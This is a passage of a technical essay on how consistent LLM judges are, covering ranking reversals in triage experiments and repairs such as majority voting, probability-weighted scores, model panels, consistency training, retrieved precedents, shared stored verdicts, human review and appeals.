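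The study used records of 698 families, 561 young people and 325 single adults from St. Louis, and 500 emergency visits from a Boston hospital. Three small open-weight models judged pairs of these records at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking, repeated the process, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ). The table converts tau into the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, which is (1 − τ) / 2.

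| Judge | Families: ζ | Families: pairs reversed | Young people: ζ | Young people: pairs reversed | Patients: ζ | Patients: pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 6.0% | 0.92 | 3.8% | 0.90 | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.82 | 5.8% | 0.85 | 5.6% | 0.84 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 3.5% | 0.84 | 3.8% | 0.82 | 5.1% |

Qwen's rankings of families were the most stable in the table, but their 3.5% reversal rate still means that the average family switched order with about 24 of the other 697 between runs. With Llama, it switched order with about 42. The paper ranks Qwen first for stability in every group, but its lead among young people and emergency patients was too small to matter.

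These reversals partly reflect which pairs each run compared. To save time, each run used only a random 40% of the possible pairs, so the two runs compared mostly different pairs. This alone can change a ranking substantially. In a simulation with 30 cases, the researchers kept the result of every comparison fixed and changed only which 20% of the pairs each run used, and the tau between rankings was just 0.55. An agency with an unstable ranking may therefore need more comparisons, and a different model might not help.

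Checking for circles takes less work than checking for instability. The researchers had each model compare all 435 pairs among 30 people, which gave a reasonable estimate of how often circles occurred in the full list. This works because three people picked at random from a random sample are as likely to form a circle as three picked from the whole list. The paper also found that the rate of circles stays about constant as the list grows. This finding is weaker than it looks because the shorter lists were random samples from the longer ones, so the average rate would have stayed the same for any judge.

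Even a low rate of circular triples can affect many lists. In an experiment on judging summaries, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found that only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular on average, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one. A list of ten items contains 120 triples, so a 1% rate produces about one circular triple per list.

Interpreting the models' answers was another source of error in the triage experiment. The answers sometimes gave one household as the decision but then gave reasons for choosing the other, so the researchers used a second model to determine which household was intended. Larger, newer models might make fewer such mistakes, but the records were too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and a real agency could face the same restriction.

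The study measured consistency and did not test whether the rankings were right. It also counted all reversed pairs equally, although swapping two patients at the same urgency level may do little harm, while putting someone with a minor complaint ahead of someone in cardiac arrest could be fatal. Nurses had given the 500 patients urgency levels from 1 to 5, and about 42% of the possible pairs shared a level.

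## Making shared judgments steadier

The simplest repair for an inconsistent judge is to ask it several times and use the most common verdict. If one run returns the judge's usual verdict with probability *p*, a majority of *n* runs (with *n* odd) returns it with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*.

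| One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 55% | 59% | 63% |

Majority voting works well when the model gives the same verdict in a large majority of runs, but it helps little when the verdicts are almost evenly split. If the model gives one verdict 55% of the time, two users who each take the majority of eleven runs still get different verdicts 46% of the time, compared with just under 50% if each uses a single run.

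A majority vote also tends to return the judge's most common verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. If the judge gets a case wrong on 70% of runs, a majority of five runs gets it wrong 84% of the time. When a model repeats its errors, voting barely affects accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, five votes raised one small model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%.

A five-call majority vote can stop once three calls agree, because the remaining calls can't change the result. This takes an average of 3.9 calls when *p* is 0.7 and 3.2 when it is 0.95.

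*The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least 10 runs at a temperature of 0, with 20 for published results and 50 for decisions such as whether to release a model. The ten-run minimum is poorly supported, because the paper calculated it using verdicts at a temperature of 1, which varied much more. The paper also suggests running a few votes on everything and adding more only where they split, which is more useful advice.

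A majority vote discards the margin, so 5–4 counts the same as 9–0. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the margin when a judge compares two answers and may declare a tie. They calculate

margin = ½ ln[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)]

which is 0.09 for 5–4 and 1.15 for 9–0. A set of human-labeled cases then shows how large a margin, given the number of tie votes, should count as a win. In one test on factual accuracy, the average error with twelve votes was 0.45 by this method and 0.65 by majority vote, where mistaking a win for a tie counts as 1 and picking the wrong winner counts as 2. The labeled cases are the main cost, and a team may need to recalibrate whenever it changes the prompt. On pairs that people had rated as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie between 12% and 38% of the time,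 depending on which of three similar prompts it got.

### Using the probabilities instead of the answer

If the verdict is the first thing a model writes, a single call can reveal *p*. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and compares them with the tokens that mean no:

*p* = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

Every consumer can then see 0.6, where separate draws would have told some of them "yes" and others "no".

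For scores, the equivalent is the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one essay a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean of a model's judgment distribution agreed with human preferences more often than its most likely judgment did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without explaining its scores, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs, and in 72% of those the better answer had the higher mean.

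The gain doesn't hold for every task. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the weighted score raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation with human labels from 0.71 to 0.77 on sentence similarity, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.24 on a benchmark of chatbot answers.

This method suits judges that answer immediately. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a brief explanation before scoring, the spread of its score probabilities fell by more than half, because most of the randomness was then in the explanation. Many hosted reasoning models also don't return token probabilities. If a service converts the probability back into "yes" or "no" at a cutoff of 0.5, a case at 0.501 can still flip, because server load alone can move the probability by more than 0.001.

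### Several wordings and several models

Reruns and probabilities both measure the judge's response to one wording. To reduce the variation caused by wording, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) took one vote from each of five paraphrases and accepted a verdict only if more than half agreed. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had no majority after all five votes.

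On three datasets, the accepted verdicts correlated better with human scores than the average of the five votes did. But this rule leaves out the cases with no majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average for those cases, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare five wordings with five reruns of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from asking more often.

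To save calls, they trained a small model to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority, and used the other wordings only when the first verdict might not match. They estimate that this reduces the number of calls from five to about two and recovers 86% of the full vote's decisions. But their calculation of the number of calls treats every first verdict as one that needs no further votes. On tasks with more than two scores, 56% of first verdicts didn't match a majority, and the small model's error rates then imply about three calls.

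A panel of different models can offset the severity of any one of them. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) has GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 vote on each part of an answer, so Gemini, the strictest of the three, can't fail a part by itself. A panel can also reduce the effect of prompt wording. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) chooses a jury for each case by predicting which models will be reliable on it. A small change to the prompt moved about 30% of individual scores by one point but hardly changed the jury's scores.

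Panels help less with errors that models share, as the prediction-market tests showed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on three sets of questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another.

| Question set | Panel of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94% on the first set. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, and the last four judges added little to the first five.

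The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair to panels, since a team needs labeled cases to find out which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first set, so a team choosing one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar pattern. For 23 pairs of AI systems, it measured how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the system people preferred. A majority vote of five models succeeded on 20 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each succeeded on 22, but GPT-6 Luna succeeded on only 7. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to avoid relying on a bad judge, though it may do worse than a judge that a team has tested and found to be good.

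Combining the models' probabilities may preserve more information than counting their votes. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to weight each judge's score probabilities differently for each case. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was higher than the best single judge's in 12 of 16 tests, and 0.04 higher on average across all 16.

### Publishing the spread

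*Opinion fuzzing* means asking several models a question, in several wordings and from several perspectives, then publishing the spread of answers. The perspectives come from instructions such as "answer as a skeptic" or "answer as a specialist in the field".

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question in four wordings and from two perspectives, giving 24 answers. Sixteen say "yes" and eight say "no". If all eight "no" answers come from one model, the models disagree and the wording hardly matters. If they all come from two of the wordings, the question is probably ambiguous and someone should rewrite it. A majority vote would give "yes" in both cases.

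The 16–8 split depends on which models and wordings the organizer included, and adding a fourth model could change it, so it isn't a 67% probability that "yes" is right. Simulated perspectives may also differ from those of real skeptics or specialists. If every model makes the same error, the spread will be narrow and misleading. Opinion fuzzing makes most sense for a judgment that many people will rely on, since they can share the cost of the extra calls.

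### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give matching answers to equivalent requests. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. It first learned to follow scoring criteria, then to ignore features such as the length and order of the answers. In the last stage, it earned a reward when its separate scores for two answers implied the same winner as its direct comparison of them. After training, its scores and comparisons still matched only 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the original model. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose more, from 70% to 77%.

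The result depends on what the training rewards. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the user's gender. The reward was higher when the two answers had similar *entropy*, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. After training, the average entropy of answers for men and women was closer, though the original gaps weren't statistically significant.

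Entropy is a weak measure of whether two recommendations agree. "Choose A, not B" and "Choose B, not A" contain exactly the same characters and so have the same entropy. A reward for matching verdicts would avoid this problem, but a judge could earn it by answering "yes" to everything, so the training also needs to reward correct verdicts.

Someone testing a trained judge should also compare the effect of rewording the prompt with the variation between identical reruns, as *JudgeSense* (2026) does. Across the 25 judges it tested, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

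### Showing the judge its past decisions

Courts keep their decisions consistent partly by following precedent, and a company can likewise show a model its past decisions in similar cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 65 borderline requests under the policies of nine companies and agencies, such as refund and warranty rules.

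Precedents made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdict on one refund request consistent, but they also determined what the verdict was. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Without precedents, the model approved the refund in three of six runs. The researchers then added three nearly identical cases that the policy did not cover. The model approved the refund in none of six runs when the records showed that the company had denied those cases, and in all six when they showed that it had approved them.

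Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and the two larger GPT models showed no detectable tendency to do so. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points.

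Removing the recorded decisions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the facts of the old cases also affect the models' judgments. Approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower after they saw cases that deserved approval than after they saw cases that deserved denial. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water may seem a minor problem after a case about a rental with no water at all. On the requests that people had also judged, showing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol similar cases with the correct decisions reduced their agreement with the human answers by 20 and 15 points, respectively.

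Precedents can therefore make a judge repeat a mistake consistently. When the researchers reversed every decision in a searchable store of cases, DeepSeek's approvals moved 25 points toward the reversed decisions. If a system automatically saves its own verdicts as precedents, one chance verdict on a borderline case could decide many similar cases later. A person should check borderline decisions before they enter the store. The effect was much weaker when the precedents were variants of a different request, so precedents may do little for cases that only loosely resemble earlier ones.

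### Rules for a shared verdict

An institution can also make a judge's verdicts more consistent without changing the judge. If ten consumers need a verdict on the same case, they can store one verdict and share it instead of each asking separately. They can also pool their calls and take the majority verdict. On a case where *p* is 0.7, if each consumer makes a separate call, an average of three will get the less usual verdict. If they instead share the majority verdict from nine calls, all ten will get the usual verdict 90% of the time, with one fewer call.

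The stored record should include the exact model version, full prompt, settings, date, any evidence the judge found and every raw answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* shows why the raw answers matter. Pairs of models debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But the software had counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A and hadn't saved the originals, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

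Consumers can use the date to judge whether a verdict may be outdated. A fact-check needs a new verdict when important new evidence appears, and a score may need to be redone when the institution changes model versions. The institution can postpone that change by pinning a version, and can use anchor cases to measure how much scores shift afterward.

The institution should set the number of runs and the rule for combining their answers before it sees any of them. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a 3–2 result can ask for two more runs and stop if the result changes. The rule also needs to cover ties, refusals and unreadable answers.

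Reporting the spread takes almost no extra work once the runs exist. If the result is given as "Yes, in 6 of 11 runs", people using the judgment can see that the runs disagreed, which they couldn't tell from "Yes" alone. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* is a good example for a larger set of verdicts. It reports that a single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts 97.7% of the time, that repeating the judgments moved its main percentages by less than one point, and which two labels the judge confused most often.

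An institution can send close cases to a person. If it does so whenever five runs split 3–2, the chance of sending a case is

10*p*²(1 − *p*)²

The chance that five runs split 3–2 is 2% when *p* is 0.95, 44% when it is 0.7 and 61% when it is 0.55. Even at 0.55, 39% of cases would get an automatic verdict because at least four of the five runs happened to agree. For scores, the equivalent is to send a case for review if its average falls within a set distance of the pass mark.

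This rule can't catch an error that every run shares. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first set, and 9% of those answers were wrong. So people should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### When the steady verdict is wrong

The main objection to these repairs is that if a steady verdict is wrong, everyone who relies on it gets the same error. Batch-invariant kernels, repeated votes and consistency training don't address this, because they make a verdict more repeatable without checking whether it is right.

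An appeal helps the affected person only if the second judge is likely to notice the mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three other models 84 cases that one judge had gotten wrong with high confidence. GPT-6 Luna repeated 81 of the errors, Gemini 80 and DeepSeek 81. Human raters had disagreed on some of these cases, which may explain part of the overlap. Still, an appeal to any of the three models would have changed very few of the verdicts. A person who can consider new evidence is a better final judge, though a more expensive one.

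Appeals also need limits, because giving rejected applicants extra tries leads to more wrongful acceptances. Allowing only one appeal, open to anyone with a stake in the verdict and decided by a different judge, avoids most of this problem. The new verdict should replace the stored one so that everyone who uses it gets the correction.

Common verdicts are also easier to correct. When ten consumers hold separate verdicts, someone who finds an error in one has no easy way to correct the others. An error in a common verdict spreads further, but one successful appeal can fix it for everyone. This works only if consumers can undo what they did in the meantime, which is easier for a fact-check label than for a bet that has already paid out.

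Institutions can also limit how far an error spreads by each choosing a different judge, as long as the judges don't share the error.

| Repair | Variation it treats | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes | Rerun | Close cases and repeated errors |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Rerun, from server load | Ordinary random sampling, unless the seed is fixed |
| Token probabilities | Rerun, if the verdict comes first | Wording variation and version drift |
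| Votes across wordings | Wording and rerun | Cases with no majority |
| Panel of models | Rerun, and some wording variation and version drift | Errors the models share |
| Opinion fuzzing | Shows rerun and wording variation and differences between models | The choice of a final verdict |
| Consistency training | Wording | Consistent errors |
| Past decisions | Possibly rerun and wording, on near-identical cases | Mistakes in the stored decisions |
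| Stored common verdict | Rerun and wording, between consumers | Errors that reach everyone |
| Version pinning | Version drift, until retirement | Rerun and wording variation |
| Anchor cases | Version drift in severity | Changes in the order of cases |
| Fixed number of runs | Selective use of rerun variation | Shopping among wordings and models, unless the rule fixes those too |
| Human review of close cases | Rerun, near the threshold | Errors on which every run agrees |
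| Appeal to a different judge | None directly; it can correct repeated errors | Errors the second judge shares |
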